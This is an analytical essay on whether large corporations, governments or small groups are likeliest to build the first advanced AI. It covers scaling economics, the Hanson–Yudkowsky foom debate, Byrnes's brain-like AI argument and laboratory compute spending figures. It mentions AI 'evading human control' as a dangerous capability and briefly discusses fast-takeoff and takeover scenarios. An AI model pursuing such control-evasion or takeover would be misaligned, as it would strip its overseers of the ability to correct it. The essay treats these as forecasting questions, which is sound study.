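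Suppose that training a system with some new capability would cost $100 billion today, and that efficiency improves tenfold every two years. (OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.) The table shows when each of three builders could afford the system if their budgets stay fixed.

| Builder | Budget | Efficiency gain needed | Years until affordable |
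|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | $10 billion | 10 times | 2 |
| Smaller company | $100 million | 1,000 times | 6 |
| Hobbyist | $10,000 | 10 million times | 14 |

When the hobbyist builds the system, the corporation can still afford a million times as much compute. If the corporation also increases its budget tenfold every two years, it reaches the capability after one year, and the other dates don't change.

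With a scaling exponent of 0.1, a corporation with a million times a hobbyist's compute always has about a quarter of the hobbyist's removable error. But that ratio may stop mattering as both errors approach zero. Pilz and colleagues describe such performance ceilings, citing software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and left the leaders little to gain. A ceiling affects who builds the first AI only if it lies below the milestone. The leaders would then stall at the ceiling while smaller builders caught up, and the winner would be whoever found a way past it, perhaps at little cost.

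The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting flaws in software, helping to design biological weapons, or evading human control. Pilz and colleagues expect most of these to appear first in the general-purpose models of the largest investors and to spread as costs fall. Governments would then have a limited time to prepare defences. Some specialised systems are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3. Theft or publication of a model's parameters can also spread a capability to people who could never have paid for the training, but only after somebody has built the model.

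The model assumes that performance rises with spending and that everyone has access to the same methods. Its conclusion that the largest investor will be first follows from these assumptions, so the model is not evidence for it. Pilz and colleagues argue that in practice the leaders have further advantages, including unpublished algorithms and custom chips. The result would reverse if a small builder had a much better algorithm of its own. Otherwise, falling costs help the small builder match the leaders' earlier performance while the leaders continue to improve.

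### Whether a government would take over

If the cost and the stakes keep rising, a state might build the first advanced AI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

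He bases this mainly on national security. He thinks private companies can't protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no government would leave a decisive military technology under a CEO's command. He also doubts that companies in a race would slow down to deal with safety problems. To show how quickly the US government can move, he cites early 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring the pandemic to spending more than 10 percent of national income on it.

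The idea has had some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". But cost alone may not require state control. Aschenbrenner himself expected big technology companies to be willing to invest many hundreds of billions of dollars each, according to Axios' summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

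Critics reply that governments usually buy what their armies depend on. Steel, electricity, jet engines and computers mostly come from private industry, and governments keep only the last steps of weapon-making secret. Governments control an unusually large share of nuclear weapons production. If AI is more like electricity, an input to thousands of products, a state can protect its military uses without running the laboratories. The comparison is weaker if a trained model can do most tasks without further work, because a spy who copied its parameters would have nearly the whole product.

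Timing also weakens Aschenbrenner's forecast as an answer to who will be first. He is writing about superintelligence and expects officials to act once AI has done something that frightens them. A system about as capable as an average human might already exist by then, in which case the government would take over only its successors.

A state project would support Goetz's reasoning more than his wording. He named large corporations as the likely builders, but one of his examples of a large investment was the moon landing, a government programme. Aschenbrenner says the project he describes might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so a corporation might still build the system under contract.

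### The best model and the largest training run

One objection to this argument is that the leading model doesn't always come from the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of text, then refine it in post-training. New post-training techniques for reasoning, which appeared around September 2024, let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. As a rough illustration, Epoch suggests that $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks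 this would have taken more time and experimental compute than the company could spare.

Rivals had already shown that a smaller model could outperform a larger one. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

But the final training run is a poor measure of what a model cost. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. These figures are uncertain because they draw on press reports of OpenAI's projections. Even so, GPT-5 and the techniques that made its cheaper training possible came from one of the largest spenders.

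The argument that the largest spenders will be first is good for predicting whether corporations will beat hackers, but weaker for predicting which corporation will win. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. A regulator who watched only the largest runs could therefore miss the first advanced AI even if a very rich company built it. The evidence from Mertens and colleagues also calls for caution, because their main analysis leaves out reasoning models. When they added ten, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

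### When rich companies back the wrong method

A large budget is little help to a company whose method can't reach the milestone. People who expect the largest spenders to be first reply that several rich companies can back different methods, and only one of them has to be right. If four companies each have a 30 percent chance of choosing a dead end, and they choose independently, the chance that all four fail is under 1 percent. If all four choose the same method, that chance is 30 percent.

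Real companies don't choose independently. Researchers move between them and take ideas with them, and after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies released their own within months. Having many rich companies therefore protects less against a shared mistake than it would if they chose independently.

But copying also helps the largest spenders, because a company that has backed the wrong method can switch when somebody else finds a better one. Epoch AI's essay on compute gaps reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning technique within about two weeks of its announcement. It also notes that large laboratories can copy small ones, especially those that publish their models. A small builder with a better method would therefore have to keep it secret, or reach the milestone before a company with far more compute could adopt it. That would be easiest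 if the method were so efficient that its first working version was already the first advanced AI, because rivals would see nothing worth copying before then.

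## The case that a small group or one person could be first

People who think a small builder could be first believe that the hard part of building AI is finding the right algorithm, and that money does little to speed up the search. If so, the largest spenders would be using their compute on the wrong kind of system, or would build the right kind only after someone else showed them how. In the contest model, this view implies a low beta.

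### A brain in a box in a basement

The best-known version of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He debated the economist Robin Hanson on their blogs in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both rounds. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities. They mainly argued about whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world, which would require it to build advanced AI before anyone else.

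In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen. In this scenario, a programming team much like those of the time combines some deep new insights with other scientists' published work. It works in its basement for a while and creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The team has to pay for only the last part of the work, because the rest has already been done and published.

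He guessed that about ten more insights were needed. He was sure the number was more than one and less than a thousand, and thought it was probably less than a hundred. He formed this intuition by comparing what reference works on the mind already explained with what they left open.

Yudkowsky argued that the number should be small. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which he took at least 90 percent to be junk, and its 30,000 or so genes have to build the whole body. The brain's design must fit into part of that, which makes it simpler than the Windows Vista operating system. But this only limits the length of the brain's description. A short design can still be very hard to find, and Yudkowsky himself said that evolution took billions of years to produce this one.

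Eliezer Yudkowsky also expected a threshold that AI must cross before it becomes very capable. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, yet nobody can raise one to be a scientist. He compared this to dialling a phone number, which doesn't work if only 90 percent of the digits are right. If AI is like that, a team close to the threshold has little to show for it, so investors have no reason to prefer it to a team that is far away. That would weaken the cycle in which revenue from a leading model funds its successor.

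When someone asked about governments, Yudkowsky replied that he thought building AI took good methods, well-chosen researchers, and the freedom to work without having to show results in two years. He didn't think it was a matter of adding more people or computers. A large company could meet those three requirements, but it would have no great advantage over a small group that also met them.

### Hanson's reply

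Hanson gave the basement scenario a small chance, and was glad somebody was working on it. He thought brains are powerful mostly because they hold a vast stock of knowledge, routines and strategies, and that their overall architecture matters less. He compared a mind to New York. A planner could build a better-designed city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is made good by lots of people doing lots of specific things.

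Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Few small groups have ever been so far ahead on such an important technology. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He also argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

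Hanson added that a team working alone gives up everybody else's improvements. A programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, because more people can improve it. If teams in several basements had similar machines and traded improvements, all the machines would get better, and a team that kept to itself would need a huge advantage to compensate.

If an AI needs thousands of small insights, as Hanson argues, the advantage goes to whoever can pay people to find and assemble them. But if those insights circulate freely, as he also argues, nearly anyone might add the last one. Sharing makes it hard for a small builder to stay far ahead, which was Hanson's main point, but a small builder could still be first by a few weeks.

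Early on, Hanson listed factors that increase or reduce the gap between the best competitor and the others, and Yudkowsky accepted the list. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, and shrinks when competitors can learn what the others are doing. The two men disagreed about how far AI research depends on a few crucial choices, and how much competitors can learn about each other's research.

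Hanson also allowed for one exception, a computer model of a scanned human brain, which would be useless until it was nearly perfect. If scanning were the last problem to be solved, he expected a big consortium to pay for the final scan. If the last problem were modelling brain cells, the breakthrough would be harder to predict and more disruptive.

### How the debate has aged

Hanson's view of the cost has held up better than Yudkowsky's so far. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability. The systems that now come closest need far more computing power. He also observed that AI projects used little of each other's work, and compared them to separate species. Most leading projects have since adopted the same basic design, the transformer, so one laboratory's improvement often works in another's models.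 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in many small ways.

The evidence is more mixed on whether an AI needs humanity's accumulated knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky considered this strong evidence for his side. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without such knowledge. Language models, which handle a far wider range of tasks, learn from much of what people have written.

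None of this rules out a cheap method. Yudkowsky could be right that a desktop computer is enough, and researchers may have found an expensive method first. But if the expensive method reaches the milestone before a cheap one does, the largest spenders will still be first.

### How common are valuable secrets?

In 2021 Yudkowsky resumed the argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano said that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that the bigger the rewards, the more people are already trying. He therefore found it rare, in a large industry such as machine learning or semiconductors, for a small idea to have a big effect without much further work. The Wright brothers could build the first aeroplane with little competition partly because it was worth so little. Aircraft became important only after much more development,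 and by then there was an industry.

Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work. But he said Christiano's conclusion also required that AI take something like $100 billion, that several parties invest $10 billion each before then, and that these earlier investments already pay off because progress is smooth. He thought an invention sometimes takes 20 or even 200 people, and that core research teams often don't scale well past 50. Fifty researchers at $200,000 each cost $10 million a year, which is more than a small builder has. So this argument supports the case for a start-up with a few good investors better than the case for one person at home.

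Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger suggested that they disagreed about secrets, meaning important facts that few or no people know and that give their holder an edge. If secrets are common, a small group can have one that is worth more than a corporation's budget. But if valuable secrets attract enough searchers, the most valuable ones will be found early, usually by the organisations that employ the most searchers.

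Rohin Shah, another AI researcher in the discussion, reasoned that if only about one technology in 20 has had a sudden large effect, forecasters should start with about a 5 percent chance that AI will have one. He would raise that estimate if he learned that AI would work on an entirely new principle, as nuclear bombs did, but he saw no sign of that.

Bensinger thought that we can learn little about AI from such counts. A nuclear bomb required rare materials and a huge project because of the physics of the atom, and nobody could have learned this from a survey of steam engines and telescopes. If the physics had been different, the bomb might have been built by someone like Andrew Wiles, who worked on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for seven years. Even a perfectly efficient market can't reflect facts that nobody has discovered.

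Bensinger's argument is a good reason to put the chance of a small group being first above zero, but not to put it high, because an undiscovered fact about intelligence could just as well make AI more expensive. Christiano's argument gets stronger as the industry grows, since every additional billion pays for more people to look for cheap methods. He has written elsewhere that nine people taking over the world with AI looks even less likely than it did in the original debate, now that AI projects cost billions.

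However, more spending helps only if it pays for a broad search. A company that is doing well with language models has good reason to spend its next billion on better ones, so unrelated ideas may get little more attention than they did ten years ago.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the decisive idea is of this kind. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends a scenario close to Yudkowsky's and admits that most of his colleagues consider it extremely unlikely or already refuted.

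He begins with the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. With this same design, unmodified, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Nobody knows how it works. The dozens of theories contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are toys. So at least one very powerful learning method exists that AI researchers haven't found.

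Byrnes's test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He says that language models will never pass, whatever their developers add. He expects another kind of AI, which he calls brain-like, to pass, and guesses that this kind is 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes's third claim is that the new method will need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, and puts the requirement at a thousandth or less of the training compute of 2022's language models. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, ten of them would need 58 days, and at $3 an hour per processor the run would cost about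 $42,000, which many hobbyists could afford. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known.

Finally, he expects that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence will take little research, perhaps between zero and 30 person-years. At $200,000 a year, 30 person-years would cost $6 million. Language models improve by imitating human text, which gives them powerful abilities quickly but, he argues, also naturally limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything useful, and after that it would soon pass human level.

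This also gives Byrnes an answer to Hanson's argument about thousands of small insights. In a passage added in July 2026, he argues that it is partly misleading to say language models advanced through a long series of improvements. To the extent that this is true, he attributes it to the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

### Which step carries the weight

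The first step is the easiest to accept, because brains exist and learn some things from far less data than language models do. But this only shows that another method is possible. However cheap that method is, a small builder can be first only if language models don't reach the milestone before somebody finds it. Byrnes believes they won't, but says he won't argue for this.

Byrnes also sets a much higher standard than Goetz. Hardly any human could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year without help. Goetz asked about a system that matches an average person at most mental work, and several people say language models already do. Even if Byrnes is right about everything that follows, he could be wrong about Goetz's question, because a large corporation could build the first AI that meets Goetz's standard before a small group builds the first superintelligence.

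The low compute requirement is the second most important part of the case. If the new method needed a data centre, a small group might invent it but would have to sell it or join a company that could run it. Byrnes doesn't defend his compute estimate in the post and refers readers to an earlier essay. He says the estimate rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that a new method may appear but disputes that it would need little compute at first. The commenter argues that people will have a weak version before a complete one, and that the weak version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Someone with a large cluster could still run it, probably in combination with a language model. The commenter therefore expects AI running on a large cluster to automate large parts of AI research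 more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

The commenter also doubts that AlphaZero is a good example of passing the human level with little extra compute. Judging from published training curves, a Go program needs roughly 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled amateur to far beyond the best professional. The largest spenders can afford that increase at once, while a hobbyist would have to wait for prices to fall.

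In a separate comment, the same person gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. That estimate excludes small teams that need a year or that stop at the level of an average human, so the chance that a small builder is first in Goetz's sense could be higher.

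### Short programs and small models

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, gave a simpler argument in a 2022 interview. He thought that the code for a general AI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write, unlike a web browser or an operating system. The same year, he raised $20 million for his own AI company, Keen Technologies. In 2025 he presented its research on programs that learn to play old Atari games, including one that received the screen image through a camera and moved a real joystick with a robot. The research was serious but still a long way from doing an average human's mental work.

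Carmack may well be right that the program will be short. But a short program can be expensive to discover and to train. The commenter who replied to Byrnes thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to work out what to put in it. Carmack's $20 million is several times what a small builder has.

Training might become cheap as well. Another forum commenter estimated in 2023 that the practical minimum cost of training a general AI was already $5,000 to $10,000 given very large improvements in algorithms, or $100,000 to $200,000 given moderate ones. The commenter expected the minimum to fall about tenfold in five years. The commenter decided not to publish the report behind these numbers, saying it gave too clear a roadmap, so only a small circle of people can check them.

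The commenter did suggest one way to lower costs, which is to start a small network from what a large one has already learned. This would save money, but somebody has to pay for the large network first.

Some small models also do surprisingly well on narrow tests. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer to improve it. She reported scores of 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 8 percent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Those scores beat several large language models at the time, though the largest companies' models have since far exceeded both. Training took about three days on four H100 GPUs, which would cost less than $900 at $3 an hour for each GPU.

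The result shows that one person with a good idea can beat much larger models at a task those models weren't built for, but not that the idea would work elsewhere. The model was so cheap in large part because it is narrow. It learned only from puzzles of this kind, including the worked examples that come with the test puzzles, and it can't process text.

### Keeping an insight long enough

AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012, came from a small team, so small groups clearly can have ideas that large ones lack. To be first, a small builder must also finish before a large laboratory has the same idea. A rough formula for its chance is

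*P* = *q* × *s*/(*s* + *r*) × e^(−*t*/*m*).

Here *q* is the chance that a cheap enough method exists and that nobody reaches the milestone another way first. Small builders find such methods at rate *s* and large laboratories at rate *r*. Once a small builder has the method, it needs *t* months longer to finish than a laboratory would, and a laboratory takes an average of *m* months to discover or copy the method. The last factor assumes that the chance of a laboratory doing so is the same every month.

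Suppose that small builders make a third of the relevant discoveries, and that a small builder would need twelve months to finish where a laboratory would need three. The small builder then needs a nine-month lead to finish first. Assuming a cheap method exists, the chance that a small builder is first is 23 percent if laboratories take an average of two years to catch on, 7 percent if they take six months, and 0.4 percent if they take two months. If the chance that a cheap method exists is only one in five, each of these figures should be divided by five.

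These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what someone who expects a small builder to be first has to defend. A cheap method must exist, the small builder must be likely to find it, and the laboratories must be slow to notice.

Byrnes thinks they would be slow because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds. Until then, it would be like a niche research topic with some enthusiasts and perhaps a few commercial uses, which most people ignore. He doesn't rule out that a single training run could take it from irrelevance to superintelligence. In that case, *t* is close to zero and the last factor is close to one.

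But he also says that the researchers working towards such a method experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code online, where large laboratories can read them. The laboratories may ignore most of what they read, but only one of them needs to try the right idea on a large cluster. Yudkowsky's team planned to avoid this by keeping its own insights private while hoping that everyone else published. A team that does this gives up the reviewers, collaborators and investors that publication attracts.

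### Free research and hired machines

Small builders have more help than they had in 2008. They can download other people's code and trained models, and AI assistants can write programs and run experiments for them. Someone with a good idea who couldn't program a cluster of processors used to need a colleague who could, but an assistant may now be enough. The assistant also already contains some of the thousands of small insights Hanson describes.

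Byrnes expects language models to help find the next method, but only as software libraries and search engines do. Even if they prove more useful than that, small builders may not gain on large ones. An assistant that makes everybody ten times as productive raises *s* and *r* together, so the small builders' share of discoveries doesn't change. Their share grows only if the assistant replaces something that only the laboratories have, such as a staff of engineers. The assistant would probably also shorten a small builder's remaining work, but it would help a laboratory read every new paper, test whatever looks promising and find the same idea sooner.

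## How spending on frontier AI is distributed

Published figures for AI spending range from a few hundred million dollars to more than $700 billion, because some cover a training run, some a laboratory's yearly budget and some the construction of data centres. Goetz's argument is about how much a builder spends trying to be first, and the laboratory's budget is the closest of these measures to that amount.

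### Data centres, laboratories and training runs

The largest figures for AI spending are for capital spending on data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. These totals do not measure what each company spends on trying to build the first advanced AI, because the money pays for buildings and processors that will last several years, and the owners rent out much of the capacity or use it for other products.

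A laboratory's own spending is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing support the estimate. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the first half at $8.95 billion, which leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

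Some of this money pays for serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent of the first-half bill went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That share may have been lower in the third quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity because customers wanted more than it could supply.

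OpenAI spends more. Its research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to leaked accounts described in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the 2025 amount. For 2026, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute for all purposes. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80 percent more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, gives expected revenue of $35 billion, which implies total outlays of roughly $80 billion. The cash figures come from unnamed people who know the company's finances.

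A single training run costs far less than a laboratory spends in a year. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

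Two rough calculations suggest the trend still holds. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in 2024 cost about $480 million in total. If GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 processors ran for three months at $4 an hour each, its training cost about $860 million. The three months and the $4 are both guesses, and halving either would halve the result.

### From the largest spenders to one person

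The table below compares yearly spending on research and training compute, excluding salaries and the cost of serving customers. It uses 2025 figures for the large laboratories because that is the last full year.

The $9 billion figure for OpenAI is Epoch AI's estimate. The table's figures for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are that estimate scaled in proportion to the computing capacity each laboratory used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match it. Its median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

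Scaling by capacity would put Anthropic's training costs at $6.1 billion, but Epoch AI cites press figures of $4.1 billion, so the other scaled figures could easily be wrong by half.

| Builder | Research and training compute per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $9 billion | Outside estimate |
| Google DeepMind | $8 billion | Scaled from OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | $5 billion | Scaled from OpenAI |
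| Anthropic | $4 billion | Press report |
| xAI | $3 billion | Scaled from OpenAI |
| Z.ai (open-weight developer) | $216 million | Outside estimate |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Outside estimate |
| Keen Technologies (start-up) | $5 million at most | Assumes its $20 million lasts four years |
| University group | $200,000 | Assumes eight rented H100s, all year |
| Individual | $3,000 | Assumes one rented H100 for 1,000 hours |

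The five largest spenders together spend about $30 billion. Ten million individuals would each have to spend $3,000 to match them. That many people may pay for AI tools, but surely far fewer try to build a general AI of their own.

Other companies must belong in the gap between xAI and Z.ai, but the amounts they spend are mostly unknown. Epoch AI says it doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon give their own frontier teams. Revenue is a poor guide to the missing budgets. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. xAI was one of them before SpaceX bought it, and it was already spending several times its income.

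### A rough tail exponent

A plot of each builder's rank against its budget, with both axes logarithmic, can show whether these budgets look like a power law. The budget falls by a factor of only about three from first to fifth place. Z.ai spends about a fifteenth as much as xAI, but Z.ai's rank is uncertain because some companies are missing. An individual with $3,000 is at the far end of the plot, ranked somewhere between ten thousand and a few million.

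The two ends are enough for a crude estimate of alpha. If *N* builders each spend at least *m*, a power law gives *N*(*m*/*x*)^α builders above size *x*. Exactly one builder spends as much as OpenAI, so setting this number to one at OpenAI's budget gives

α = ln *N* / ln(*x*_max/*m*).

OpenAI's $9 billion is three million times $3,000. The next table shows the exponent for three guesses at *N*, and how many companies would then have at least Z.ai's budget.

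| Builders spending at least $3,000 | Tail exponent | Companies with at least $216 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.77 | 18 |
| 1 million | 0.93 | 32 |

An exponent of about 0.8 is a fair summary, though it is a new calculation from rough inputs, not a published finding. In the contest model, this exponent would favour the largest spenders once beta exceeds 0.8. If each spender's chance of building the first advanced AI were proportional to its spending, the spenders in each tenfold budget band would together have about 1.6 times the chance of those in the band below.

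The estimated exponent is probably too low, because small projects are hard to find. Public companies must publish accounts, but hobbyists and doctoral students don't have to report their spending. A count that misses nine in ten small builders makes the tail look heavier than it is and gives the largest spenders too much weight. Missing a secret project at a large company would have the opposite effect, though a budget of billions of dollars is difficult to hide.

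The five largest spenders also don't fit the line very well. Taken alone, they give an exponent of about 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.7. The curve may bend downwards at the top, as a lognormal does, or five companies may be too few to estimate the slope reliably.

A power law and a lognormal can both pass through the same end points. Suppose a million people and companies are trying to build AI, and OpenAI spends the most. A power law with a minimum of $3,000 predicts between two and three companies at or above xAI's budget. A lognormal with a median of $3,000 predicts five, which is the actual number. But the lognormal also predicts about 180 companies with at least Z.ai's budget, which seems far too many, while the power law predicts 32. Neither curve fits everywhere, and the table has almost no data for the middle range, where the two disagree most. Even complete figures for a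 dozen companies wouldn't settle which fits better, since Clauset and colleagues found 100 cases too few to tell these curves apart.

### How concentrated the compute is

Chips are easier to count than dollars, and their ownership is highly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues found in a 2025 survey that companies' share of the computing power in large AI supercomputers had grown from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent, while the share held by governments and universities had shrunk.

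Concentration is weaker among developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The five developers' capacities, listed above, add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. Assuming new chips take three months to install, perhaps 16 million were running, and the five had about 38 percent of them. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the five had just over half.

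Epoch AI thinks the rest went to smaller language-model companies, to running open-weight models for customers, and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts on Instagram. Much of it could not have produced the first advanced AI because nobody was using it for that purpose, so the rest does not represent many small rivals.

The leading laboratories' share has probably risen since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Their growth would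 then have to slow to the pace of chip production, unless the world more than doubled its capital spending on AI each year.

### Rank in spending and rank in results

The ranking of AI developers by budget only loosely matches their ranking by results, so money is not the only factor. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest score on its index of overall capability, with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162.

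Amazon spends the most on data centres, but neither it nor Google, Microsoft or Meta has a model in those first three places. Capital spending is therefore a poor predictor of which laboratories lead. The compute each laboratory uses is a better predictor, because OpenAI used the most at the end of 2025. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity but almost matched its score, and Anthropic's model leads Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic. Meta's laboratory had nearly as much as Anthropic, yet Epoch AI described Meta in May 2026 as spending heavily to catch up.

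These comparisons provide little evidence about hackers, because all five laboratories spend thousands of times as much as a small builder. Ranking them tests only whether spending a few times as much as another laboratory produces better results. It does not seem to do so reliably, which fits the earlier evidence that developers differ widely in how well they use compute.

Success also brings in money to spend, so a close match between the two rankings wouldn't prove that spending caused success. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to You and Bye. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that the company spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025. That is a little under half of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid for cloud computing.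 If Anthropic spends as much on compute in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third, its bill for the year will be about $29 billion, or 57 percent of OpenAI's planned $50 billion.

xAI moved in the other direction. It built some of the largest data centres in the world, then agreed to rent all of one and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Chips went from a developer with fewer customers to one that had more demand than it could meet. Someone who looked only at who had paid for the processors would have credited them to the wrong laboratory.

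### Goetz's bet on Google

Goetz declared Google the winner in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded and eight years before Anthropic was. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye, and $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic also needed much less money to catch up than Goetz supposed. It spent roughly $28 billion on compute from 2023 to September 2026, assuming its 2024 spending fell on the trend between 2023 and 2025. Salaries would raise the total, but not to the $299 billion head start that Goetz gave Google. By September 2026, Anthropic had existed for about five years and its best model was two points behind OpenAI's.

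Google's lead in 2013 gave it a lasting place near the front of the race, though it didn't settle the outcome. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, its researchers invented the transformer, and a Google model scored within half a point of Anthropic's on ARC-AGI-3 in the autumn of 2026. Goetz's fallback claim, that Google was more likely than any other single candidate to build the first advanced AI, was reasonable in 2013, and one outcome can't refute it.

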